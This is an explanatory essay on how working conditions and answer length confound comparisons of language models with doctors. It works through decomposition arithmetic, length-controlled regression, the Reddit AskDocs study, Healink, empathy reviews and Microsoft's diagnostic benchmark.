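# Separating better conditions from better work in comparisons of AI with human professionals

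## What separates better conditions from better work

Researchers who compare AI with human professionals usually give a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) and a clinician, counselor or tutor the same task and score both. Many report that the model does better, but in most of these comparisons the two sides also worked under different conditions. The professional was busy, had no references available, or was typing in an unfamiliar chat window, while the model had as much time as it needed. A higher score can come from better work or from better conditions, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

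A doctor may answer a patient's message between two appointments, with little time to spare. *Higher electronic health record burden among women physicians in academic ambulatory medicine* (Bessen, Tackett and colleagues, 2025) examined about a year of inbox records for 187 physicians at Johns Hopkins and found that they spent an average of 36 to 56 seconds on each completed message, depending on their specialty. That figure includes test results and notes from colleagues, so a patient's question probably takes longer. *Physician Response Time When Communicating With Patients Over the Internet* (Kummervold and Johnsen, 2011) timed 14 physicians on 1,113 messages and found an average of 2.3 minutes. Some of that time is spent looking things up. In *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* (2026), a rheumatologist in Ontario describes going through the record, the last follow-up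 note and the blood work at the end of the day for someone who has no appointment. A model has no patients waiting, produces several hundred words in seconds, and doesn't need to shorten its replies as the day goes on.

### The conditions that differ

Time, availability and patience make up most of the difference. Each gives the model a structural advantage, meaning one that comes from its working conditions rather than its judgement.

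Time here means how long someone can spend on a task before having to turn to other work. The model finishes sooner than the doctor, and no other patient has to wait while it works.

Availability is whether help is there when the person wants it. In *An Internet-Based Patient-Provider Communication System*, a randomized trial from 2005, patients sent 73% of their requests and messages outside clinic hours. At Johns Hopkins, patients waited an average of five or six days for an answer to a message. The effect of availability on a comparison depends on what the study measures. A judge who reads two finished replies side by side never sees the wait, so availability cannot raise the rating. In a treatment trial where a client can open a chatbot every night but sees a therapist once a week, availability changes the dose (how much contact the client has with the treatment) and may explain the whole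 result.

Patience means staying steady through repetition, tedium and other people's distress. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025), which revisited the forum questions from a well-known ChatGPT study, found that the chatbot's replies seemed less hurried than the physicians' and contained more validation and encouragement. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a pooled difference in rated empathy of about one standard deviation in AI's favour, and suggests one likely reason is that models do not run short of time or emotional energy. It is not settled whether tiredness makes professional work worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites earlier findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics as a shift goes on, and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the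 day. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for the effect in detailed records from a national telephone advice service and did not find it. They also point out that most of the earlier evidence is retrospective and lacks preregistration. Fatigue may explain a gap between AI and professionals, but a study that offers this explanation should provide evidence for it.

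Several smaller differences accompany these. Answers differ in length, because a person with one minute to reply writes only a few sentences. One side may have references (guidelines, a search engine, the patient's file) that the other lacks. The medium may also suit one side better. A text chat puts a doctor who normally examines people at a considerable disadvantage, but not a language model. The comparator, the person or group against which researchers measure the AI, may be a specialist, a generalist outside their field or a volunteer on a forum. Finally, a study may let the model skip hard cases. For example, researchers may drop every message with a photograph attached, even though the clinic's doctors had to handle those messages.

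### Two questions, and how one passes for the other

Someone who asks whether AI "does better" may want to know who does better when AI and professionals work under the same conditions, or who does better when each works as it would in real use. The difference in score is the equal-conditions gap in the first case and the as-deployed gap in the second. Both questions are reasonable, and they can have different answers.

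Medical trials involve a similar distinction. The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* traces it to a 1967 paper by two French statisticians, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch, who separated "explanatory" trials from "pragmatic" ones. Their example compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of preparatory chemotherapy. To learn whether the chemotherapy makes radiation work better, researchers must start radiation on day 31 in both groups, even though the radiation-only patients gain nothing from the wait. To learn which treatment to offer, they start radiation at once in the radiation-only group, as any clinic would. The pragmatic design counts the chemotherapy group's delay as part of its treatment. Similarly, an as-deployed comparison should not subtract a model's constant availability, because that is part of what the clinic would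 be getting.

A study with the pragmatic design can mislead readers when it gets an explanatory headline. Suppose researchers take replies that doctors wrote during a working day, have a model answer the same messages, and find that judges prefer the model. "AI outperforms doctors" is an accurate description of the as-deployed gap, but most readers will take it to mean that the model has better medical judgement, which the study did not test. The mistake matters because different decisions call for different comparisons. A clinic manager choosing what should answer messages needs the as-deployed gap. A patient wondering whether to trust a chatbot over a specialist who has spent an hour on the case needs something closer to the equal-conditions gap. A health system might want to know how much the conditions themselves matter, since it could pay for its doctors to have more time. One of the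 ten physicians interviewed in *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* (2025) thought colleagues with the heaviest inboxes might need an extra half day to handle them.

Some studies answer neither question because their conditions are neither equal nor realistic. For example, doctors may work without the references they use every day, while the model works as usual.

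### Splitting the gap

A little arithmetic makes the problem exact. Write Q(agent, conditions) for the average score that an agent gets under given conditions. The typical study observes

Q(AI, ample) − Q(human, scarce)

and this difference always equals an equal-conditions gap plus an effect of conditions. The numbers below are invented.

| | Scarce conditions | Ample conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 65 |
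| AI | 62 | 80 |

The observed gap is 80 − 50 = 30 points. If both sides work under scarce conditions, the gap is 62 − 50 = 12 points, and the other 18 are what the AI gains from better conditions (80 − 62). If both work under ample conditions, the gap is 80 − 65 = 15 points, and the other 15 are what the human would gain from better conditions (65 − 50). The 30 points therefore split as 12 + 18 or 15 + 15, depending on which conditions both sides share.

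Both splits are valid. They differ because the AI in this example gains 18 points from good conditions while the human gains 15, and each split counts the extra 3 points in a different part. Economists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca divided wage gaps between groups into a part due to different characteristics, such as schooling, and a part due to different returns on those characteristics. Rahimi and Hashemi Nazari (2021), in *A detailed explanation and graphical representation of the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition method*, call the choice of reference the "index problem" and list several proposed solutions, including averaging the two groups' coefficients. Researchers can also report the extra points as a separate interaction term, which here gives 12 + 15 + 3. There is no formula for choosing the right reference, so researchers have to state where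 they matched conditions and why.

The split also describes the gap without showing what would happen if the conditions changed. *Decomposing mental health inequities* (2026) notes this limit in its own use of the method, which assumes no causal order among the variables. Researchers would have to give some doctors more time and measure the result before treating the 15 points as the effect of more time.

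Most studies test the AI and the professionals under only one set of conditions each, so they cover only two of the four combinations of worker and conditions. If an AI scores 80 with ample time and doctors score 50 without it, the 30-point gap is consistent with almost any score for doctors with ample time. If they would also score 80, the AI has no advantage under equal conditions. If they would still score 50, its full advantage remains, and if they would score 85, they outperform the AI.

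More time probably helps a good deal when a task involves looking things up or writing them down, but its benefit for diagnosis from a short written case is uncertain. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues had 109 participants answer 16 clinical questions from memory and then again with a literature search tool, under limits of three, six or nine minutes. With the tool, participants got 65% right when they felt little time pressure and 41% when they felt a lot. The matching answers from memory were 36% and 31% correct. These figures may overstate the effect of time pressure, because they are grouped by how rushed people said they felt, and a question that is hard to search for will make people feel rushed and answer wrongly whatever the time limit. Also, 85 of the participants were medical students. For diagnosis,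 the review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes one experiment in which physicians who were led to believe they were falling behind worked faster and diagnosed less accurately, and two others that did not reproduce the result.

Some cells can't be observed. For example, no human counselor is available at all hours. A rota could cover the night, but the AI would then be compared with a staffed service in which the client may meet a stranger each time, rather than with one counselor who is always available. Statisticians call the requirement that fails here positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) gives a simple example, in which estimating how length affects a model's ratings requires having seen that model give at least some short answers and some long ones. Because nobody has seen a human counselor with constant availability,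 any figure for that cell is extrapolation.

The AI's score under scarce conditions is also hard to interpret because a one-minute limit that ruins a doctor's answer hardly affects a model that needs ten seconds. Suppose the AI in the table still scored 80 under the limit. Matching at scarce conditions would then attribute all 30 points to the AI itself, while matching at ample conditions would still attribute 15. Researchers must decide whether a model's speed is part of its ability or part of its favourable conditions before they can equalise those conditions, and giving both sides equal minutes is only one possible answer.

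### Answer length as confounder and as mediator

Length is the hardest factor to sort out, because longer answers tend to get higher ratings and models write longer answers. Whether the difference that remains after adjusting for length is the real one depends on what made the answers longer.

In these comparisons, a confounder is a difference between the two sides, other than who is answering, that affects the score. If a website capped the doctors' replies at 500 characters and the researchers let the model write at length, length is a confounder, and removing its influence makes the comparison fairer. A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. If doctors got lower marks because they had little time and so wrote little, length mediates the effect of time on their marks. Length can also mediate the effect of better work, if one side writes more because it has thought of more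 that the patient should know and gets higher marks as a result.

The best-known adjustment comes from tests of one model against another. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, worked on a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions against a baseline's answers. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of its comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this they fitted a regression of the form

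probability of winning = logistic(model + length difference + instruction difficulty)

and then set the length term to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. The range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. As a defence against padding this works well. But it answers a hypothetical, and Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that one wants to compare the answers as though they had the same length.

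Adjusting for length is often undesirable when judging a doctor's reply. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into a part independent of length, such as trustworthiness, and a part that grows with length, the amount of information. A reply that tells a mother which symptoms should send her to the emergency room is longer because it includes that warning, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit for it.

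The adjustment can also make a difference look larger. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of education on breast cancer, part of which runs through smoking. Education raised the risk by 2 percentage points in total, but by 13 after they adjusted for smoking, because more educated women smoke less and the adjustment removed that protection. Something similar could happen with length. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4, a little short, and the model's 3.4, a little long. If the extra words annoyed some readers, trimming them would widen the model's lead. The same patients rated the physicians' answers more complete on hard questions (3.6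 out of 5) than on easy ones (3.3), which suggests that the doctors were limiting their effort and could write more when they saw a need. The model still scored higher for completeness on the hard questions, at 4.6.

### The Healink study

Researchers sometimes concede that conditions affected their own comparisons. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built Healink, a system of cooperating language-model agents that answers patients' questions after a consultation and checks its advice against their prescriptions. The central test used 85 real questions from Chinese clinics and the replies doctors had sent at the time. Sixteen physicians scored the doctors' and Healink's replies from 0 to 3 for accuracy and from 0 to 3 for completeness, without knowing who or what had written them.

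Guan and colleagues report that Healink scored higher than the doctors on both completeness (an average of 2.38 against 2.05) and accuracy (2.45 against 2.28). (The scores they list for Healink's four versions average slightly less, 2.35 and 2.42.) Completeness accounts for about two thirds of the combined gap. The doctors had been handling 40 to 60 inquiries per shift, and Guan and colleagues write that completeness in such work is "constrained not by knowledge but by time". They deliberately call the doctors' replies a reference for clinical practice and not a gold standard, and they say they are not claiming that Healink has better clinical judgment. They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that the system outperformed physicians in "authoritativeness and clinical safety" and do not mention the shifts.

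The remark about time applies only to completeness, so the smaller gap in accuracy needs its own explanation. Part of that gap may be a real difference in accuracy, and part may come from the scoring guide, which lists "omissions" as a reason to lower the accuracy score, so a short reply can lose points on both scales. Reviewers' scores were also within one point of the reference scores in only about three quarters of cases. That is loose agreement on a four-step scale when the gaps are a third of a point or less.

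Other conditions also differed. For every question, Healink automatically retrieved the patient's history, the prescriptions and the relevant guidelines, a search that takes a doctor minutes. The researchers also drew their sample only from the 8,562 text-only follow-ups out of 25,308, which left out whatever Healink could not read.

The study had no group of doctors who answered the same 85 questions with time to spare. Lack of time is a plausible explanation for what the doctors left out, but unhurried doctors might leave things out too, and neither possibility has been tested. Guan and colleagues have begun a randomized trial that compares Healink-assisted follow-up with standard care and will track readmissions, prescription refills and patient satisfaction. The doctors in the standard-care group will presumably be as busy as before.

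## ChatGPT and physicians answering patients' written questions

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) appeared five months after ChatGPT's release, and most later studies of patient messages copy or dispute its comparison. The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers answer it. Each exchange consisted of a question from October 2022 and a reply from a physician whose credentials the forum's moderators had verified. In December, the researchers pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the answer.

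Three health professionals from a team of five judged each exchange. They saw the whole question and both replies in random order, after the researchers had removed revealing phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". They chose the better reply, then gave each one separate scores from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for its "empathy or bedside manner". They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

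| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 52 | 211 |
| Average quality score | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy score | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The six exchanges printed in the paper give some idea of what the judges rewarded. One person had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The physician listed eight warning signs and advised going to the emergency room if any appeared within a day. The judges gave that reply a slightly higher quality score than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's, which scored twice as high for empathy. Another person asked about a cough that had lasted for weeks. ChatGPT suggested fluids and a humidifier, while the physician said it might be mild asthma and suggested trying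 an inhaler. Only one of three judges preferred ChatGPT's reply.

All five judges were also co-authors of the paper, and they did not score accuracy separately. In comments for journalists published as the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* (2023), the computer scientist James Davenport doubted that the blinding had worked, since length and style "surely made it obvious" which reply came from ChatGPT. A later experiment, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, showed 65 of the same exchanges to 1,454 members of the public, each of whom read one reply and was told, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. Replies scored about 0.3 points higher for empathy when readers believed a physician had written them, and about 1 point higher when ChatGPT actually had, whatever readers believed. If the original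 judges recognised ChatGPT and reacted as these readers did, recognition would have lowered its scores.

### What the volunteers were doing

The physicians on r/AskDocs were unpaid and answering strangers, with no patient file and no responsibility for the patient afterwards. In 94% of the exchanges, the physician replied once and the conversation ended there. A quarter of the replies had 17 words or fewer. To someone who had splashed bleach in an eye, the physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. That is reasonable help from a volunteer, because the person mostly wants to know whether to worry and can still see a doctor. Nobody recorded how long the volunteers took, but their replies reflect the effort a doctor puts into a stranger's question in their spare time, which may be far less than they would put into a letter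 to their own patient. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* includes a similar reservation, describing the circumstances as "voluntary, perhaps haphazard".

The same paper contains some evidence that the physicians' lack of effort showed in their replies. Research assistants who did not know who had written the replies coded them for 13 features, on a scale from 1 to 3. The replies differed most in how hurried they seemed, averaging 2.42 for the physicians and 1.11 for ChatGPT. A short reply may look hurried even if its author thought hard about it, so these scores measure impressions rather than time spent.

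Ayers and colleagues used the forum because US privacy law kept them from entering clinic messages into ChatGPT, and removing identifying details might have changed the questions. They name the forum as their main limitation. Nello Cristianini, one of the Science Media Centre's experts, thought the study could compare the two sides fairly because both had only the patient's question. He was right about the information, but the two sides still differed in effort. The format also favored ChatGPT. Twelve of the 195 physician replies asked the patient for more details, which is often good practice, but a judge has little to reward in an unanswered question.

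The result is therefore a decent estimate of the as-deployed gap on r/AskDocs, where the alternative to ChatGPT is a volunteer, but a poor guide to clinics. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, ran a similar test with 20 questions and 52 physicians as judges. They took the human replies from the forum's recent, highly rated ones. The judges preferred GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, in 78% of its 150 comparisons with those replies. The near-identical figure is hard to interpret because better human replies might have narrowed the gap while a better model might have widened it. Brooks and colleagues also did not control for length.

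### The longest physician replies

To check the effect of length, Ayers and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the longer physician replies, and ChatGPT's lead shrank. The judges preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter (95% confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%). Since 50% would mean no preference, its lead fell from 28.6 points across all replies to 12 points among the longest quarter. ChatGPT also stayed ahead on quality and empathy.

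The lengths were still unequal, so the 12 points don't measure ChatGPT's lead at equal length. The longest quarter of physician replies started at 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. The published average and quartiles imply that the physicians' longest quarter averaged at most about 175 words, and probably much less. Davenport thought it unclear whether ChatGPT would win at equal length (he gave the last figure as 60.2%, not 62.0%). The trend leaves that question open, and the data don't extend to equal lengths.

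The check also cannot separate length from effort. A volunteer who writes 150 words has probably thought longer than one who writes 15, and may have picked a question in their own specialty. ChatGPT's lead could have dropped because of the extra words, the extra care or the different questions. If the cause is extra care, the check gives a rough idea of how much ChatGPT's advantage shrinks as physicians' conditions improve. It becomes much smaller but does not disappear within the range that the volunteers covered.

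### Replies written at work and for research

Doctors also write briefly to their own patients. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared AI replies to 59 messages from electronic health records with the replies clinicians had sent. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, about three short sentences, and the AI's averaged 1,471. Thirty people from a research registry rated their satisfaction at 3.05 out of 5 for the clinicians' replies and 3.96 for the AI's. The AI had another advantage, because the researchers had tried several versions and used the one that clinicians rated best, while they used the clinicians' replies as sent.

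Longer replies from clinicians were associated with higher satisfaction, but for the AI's replies the association was not statistically significant. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with an increase of 0.23 standard deviations in satisfaction for clinicians and 0.10 for the AI. The difference is larger per character, because a standard deviation in length was about 200 characters for the clinicians and 390 for the AI. An extra 100 characters went with an increase of roughly 0.12 standard deviations in satisfaction for clinicians and 0.03 for the AI. Diminishing returns would explain this, since an extra sentence may add more to a two-sentence reply than to a 250-word one. Kim and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity lowers satisfaction. But their internal medicine results don't fit that account well, because the clinicians' replies were shortest there, at 146 characters,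 and length had almost no relation to satisfaction.

These figures cannot show how patients would rate a clinician's reply of 1,471 characters. The average AI reply was longer than the average clinician reply by about six standard deviations of clinician reply length, so almost no clinician wrote a reply that long.

*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, removes some of the difference in effort because two specialists wrote their answers for the research. They spent an average of 54 seconds on an easy question and about two minutes on a hard one. Their answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 607 for GPT-4o. Patients found the doctors' answers a little too short and the model's a little too long, but the model's were somewhat closer to the ideal length, which may have helped them.

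Of the patients, 64.9% favoured the model's answers, 18.5% favoured the doctors' and the rest had no preference. Among those with a preference, about 78% favoured the model, similar to ChatGPT's rate on Reddit. The model's answers were a little over twice as long as the doctors', whereas ChatGPT's had been four times as long, which is evidence that length wasn't the whole explanation. The comparison is loose because the judges, the model and the questions all differed.

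An independent specialist, who did not know where the answers came from, rated the model's and the doctors' answers as similarly accurate and complete, while the patients gave the model 4.5 for completeness and the doctors 3.4. The model's extra sentences may have covered things that patients wanted to know and an expert takes for granted, or only made the answers look thorough. On easy and medium questions, the specialist gave the top mark for overall quality to the model's answers more often than to the doctors', but there was no significant difference on hard ones. Of the 200 answers on each side, 13 of the model's and 9 of the doctors' needed correction, and one of the model's was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information.

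The size of the gap varies in other studies. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, clinicians rated the AI's answers 0.78 points higher than their colleagues' on a five-point scale. Participants in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* preferred AI-drafted replies by only 0.28 to 0.43 points, depending on whether they rated usefulness, satisfaction or how cared for they felt. High ratings don't guarantee that clinicians will use the replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that in live pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them and did not consistently save time.

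### Capping, matching and adjusting for length

Researchers who want to remove the effect of length can cap it, match on it or adjust for it by regression.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a 2025 review by Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, describes a 2024 study by Soroudi and colleagues of questions about breast reconstruction. ChatGPT wrote a full answer to each question and, when told to be brief, a shorter one. Medical students rated both for empathy, alongside replies from plastic surgeons and other staff. The full answers scored significantly higher than the human ones. The brief answers also scored higher, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.125). The study was too small to show that brevity had removed the advantage. Even the estimated lead for GPT-4's answers in the review's pooled analysis, 0.83 standard deviations, had a confidence interval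 that included zero (−0.09 to 1.75).

A much larger test of brevity did not compare chatbots with physicians. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people with an upcoming appointment to one of three chatbots built on the same Google model. One was a plain chatbot, and the other two followed a structured plan for preparing for a visit, one in a standard-length version and one in a concise version. The standard and concise versions did not differ significantly on any outcome. Clinicians judged 66.3% of the standard conversations and 68.0% of the concise ones comprehensive at every step.

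Patients leaned slightly towards the standard version, which scored 3 to 8 points higher on all five survey questions. For example, 77.0% of its users felt prepared for their visit, compared with 70.3% of those with the concise version. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 2 points in favour of the concise version to about 15 in favour of the standard one. Tan and colleagues note that the lack of a significant difference does not make the two versions equivalent. The result does suggest that a model can use fewer words without clinicians noticing a loss of content, but it does not show whether the model would keep its lead over a doctor.

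A word limit also doesn't change the doctors' working conditions. If ChatGPT and a busy doctor each write 50 words, the doctor still has to fit the writing between other tasks. Asking doctors for 200 words and paying them for the time would do more to equalise the conditions than shortening the model's answers.

Matching keeps only pairs of replies of similar length. This would discard nearly all the Reddit data, because the lengths of ChatGPT's and the physicians' replies barely overlap. The remaining pairs would also be unusual. In the weight-loss study, the specialists averaged 162 characters for an easy question and 345 for a hard one, so a sample of long physician answers contains a larger share of hard questions. The check by Ayers and colleagues has the same weakness, because it selects physician replies by length without holding the question constant.

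Regression keeps all the data and estimates what would have happened at equal length. Dubois and colleagues' ranking of language models, introduced earlier, uses this formula for the probability that model m beats a baseline model b on instruction x:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. The first term is the difference in strength between the two models. In the second, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference and φ is how strongly the judge favours longer answers. The tanh function flattens out, so a hundred extra words matter less when one answer is already much longer than the other. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others, and for models differing in how they handle that difficulty. As before, setting the length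 term to zero gives the length-controlled result.

As an invented example, suppose that an AI's replies are 160 words longer than the doctors' and that s is 100 words. Suppose also that the difference in strength is 0.4, φ is 1.0, and the difficulty term is ignored. Since tanh(160/100) is about 0.92, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the AI is logistic(0.4 + 0.92), or 79%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to logistic(0.4), or 60%. In this example, most of the AI's lead was due to length.

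The formula also gives 79% if the two sides are equally strong and φ is 1.43, but the length-controlled figure is then 50%. Researchers can distinguish this pair of values from the previous one only if the length difference varies between comparisons. Dubois and colleagues had plenty of variation because they could instruct a model to be concise or detailed. In comparisons with doctors, the AI's reply is nearly always longer, so the adjusted figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Researchers could collect better data by asking both the doctors and the model for short and long replies to the same questions.

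Even a well-estimated adjustment for length may remove credit for useful content. In the bleach example, ChatGPT also told the person to rinse for at least 15 minutes and to get medical help at once for significant pain or changes in vision. The regression includes only the number of words, so it doesn't distinguish those instructions from "I'm sorry to hear that". It also can't show whether the doctor left the instructions out for lack of time.

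### Reviews of empathy in written replies

Reviews that combine these studies agree on the direction of the difference. Howcroft and colleagues found 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, nearly all with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and in 13 the AI's replies were rated significantly more empathic. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data gave a difference of 0.87 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply outscores a randomly chosen professional's. The 2026 meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a difference of 1.02 standard deviations from four studies. It adds less independent support than it seems to, because six of the ten studies it covers are also in the other review. It also lists the four pooled studies inconsistently. The methods section includes Ayers and colleagues'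 study, but the results section has a study of bowel disease instead.

Results vary so much between settings that the average is a poor guide to any one clinic. I², the percentage of the variation between studies that goes beyond what chance would produce, was 97% for Howcroft and colleagues and 73% for the later meta-analysis. Individual estimates ranged from 0.15 standard deviations for questions about multiple sclerosis to 1.91 for Ayers and colleagues and 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints, with one result in favour of the professionals. For GPT-4 alone the average was 1.03, but the published figures imply that a new GPT-4 study could plausibly find anything from no difference to about two standard deviations.

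Both exceptions among the 15 studies come from dermatology. In one, physicians rated dermatologists' replies as more empathic than ChatGPT's. Laypeople's ratings also favored the dermatologists, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other, researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in chats with patients. Clinicians used more of these overall than Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, although the model expressed more compassion. The researchers pointed out that they had not told the model to be empathic, but this can't fully explain the result because the chatbots in the other studies had no such instruction either.

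The 2026 meta-analysis does not include the dermatology studies. Among the studies it does include, the exception is one on bowel disease, in which specialists and ChatGPT got almost the same empathy scores (3.95 and 3.98 out of 5) and ChatGPT did worse on excerpts from longer conversations. People also do not always prefer the more empathic reply. In a Chinese study of questions about autism, evaluators found ChatGPT more empathic but physicians more useful, and preferred the physicians' replies 46.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for ChatGPT's.

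Howick (2025), one of the reviewers, writes in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that AI has a "structural advantage" in these studies, including unlimited time to compose a reply, and blames paperwork, protocols and burnout for much of the doctors' poor showing. Howick also says that the signal was strong "even accounting for these limitations", and that the raters used validated tools. The review supports neither statement. Its pooled estimate does not correct for time, and 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, most often a single question.

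According to Howcroft and colleagues, only two of the 15 studies had clinicians replying to their own patients with access to the records. In one, *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated the AI's drafts more empathic by 0.48 standard deviations, though the drafts were also longer and harder to read. In the other, the dermatology study, physicians' ratings favoured the dermatologists by 0.99. Both results are much less favourable to the AI than the 1.91 from Reddit, as expected if doctors write more warmly to patients they know. But the dermatology study was small and used GPT-3.5, and neither study gave its clinicians extra time to write.

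## Microsoft's diagnostic system and generalist doctors on hard published cases

A diagnosis is right or wrong, so doctors don't lose marks for keeping theirs short. That makes diagnosis a cleaner test of judgement than replies to messages, although working conditions still matter. Microsoft researchers compared an AI system with doctors on hard published cases in 2025, when the doctors worked from memory. In 2026 the researchers added doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. Those doctors did better, but most of the AI's lead remained.

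Nori, Daswani and colleagues introduced both the test, SDBench, and the system, MAI-DxO, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). That paper was a preprint, released before peer review. A later version appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

### How the test works

The cases come from conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which doctors reason through a real patient's puzzling illness. Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025. The illnesses range from common ones, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, to very rare ones, such as low blood sugar caused by a tumor in a newborn.

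The participant, a doctor or an AI, first sees two or three sentences about the patient. One summary describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antibiotics have not helped her. On each turn the participant can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case and answers each request with only what a doctor could learn from that question or test. It refuses vague requests, so a participant has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". When the published case lacks a result, the gatekeeper makes one up that fits the rest of the case. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, but this revealed which lines of enquiry the published case had not followed. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as possible problems and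 agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

A second model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A 5 means the same disease or a more specific version of it. A 4 means the core disease is right and only a minor detail is missing, so treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means the general category is right but the diagnosis has a major error, such as the wrong cause. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct.

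In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 graded the diagnoses. It also ran the diagnostic system in the main results, so it might have favored its own answers. To check, physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half from the system and half from doctors. They disagreed with o3's grades on five, and thought four of those grades were too strict.

The test also adds up what each participant spends, to discourage them from ordering every available scan. A visit costs $300 however many questions the participant asks, and it ends when they order a medical test. A program matches each medical test to a price from a large US health system's 2023 list.

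### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions given to an ordinary language model, which was o3 in the preprint's main results and GPT-5 in the *Science* version. The model plays five doctors who discuss the case before each step. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. "Dr. Stewardship" proposes cheaper tests when they would work as well, and "Dr. Checklist" looks for inconsistencies and invalid test names.

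Nearly all of the system's lead over doctors comes from the underlying model, so its panel of five gives it little unfair advantage over a doctor working alone. With a bare prompt and no roles, o3 got 78.6% of cases right. With the roles it got 81.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For GPT-5 the gain was 4.3 points, from 78.9% to 83.2%, according to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper.

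The roles do save money. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel considered poisons found in the hospital in its first round, asked about hand sanitizer, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

### Doctors working from memory

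For the 2025 comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors made 764 diagnoses and got 19.9% right on average. The best doctor got 41% right. MAI-DxO got between about 80% and 85.5% right, depending on its settings.

The system's headline scores cover all 304 cases, but the doctors saw only the 56 most recent, which the researchers had kept aside while developing the system. MAI-DxO without a budget scored 83.9% on those same 56 cases, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. Most of the 56 were also published after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the result. A newer model such as GPT-5 may have been trained on more of them.

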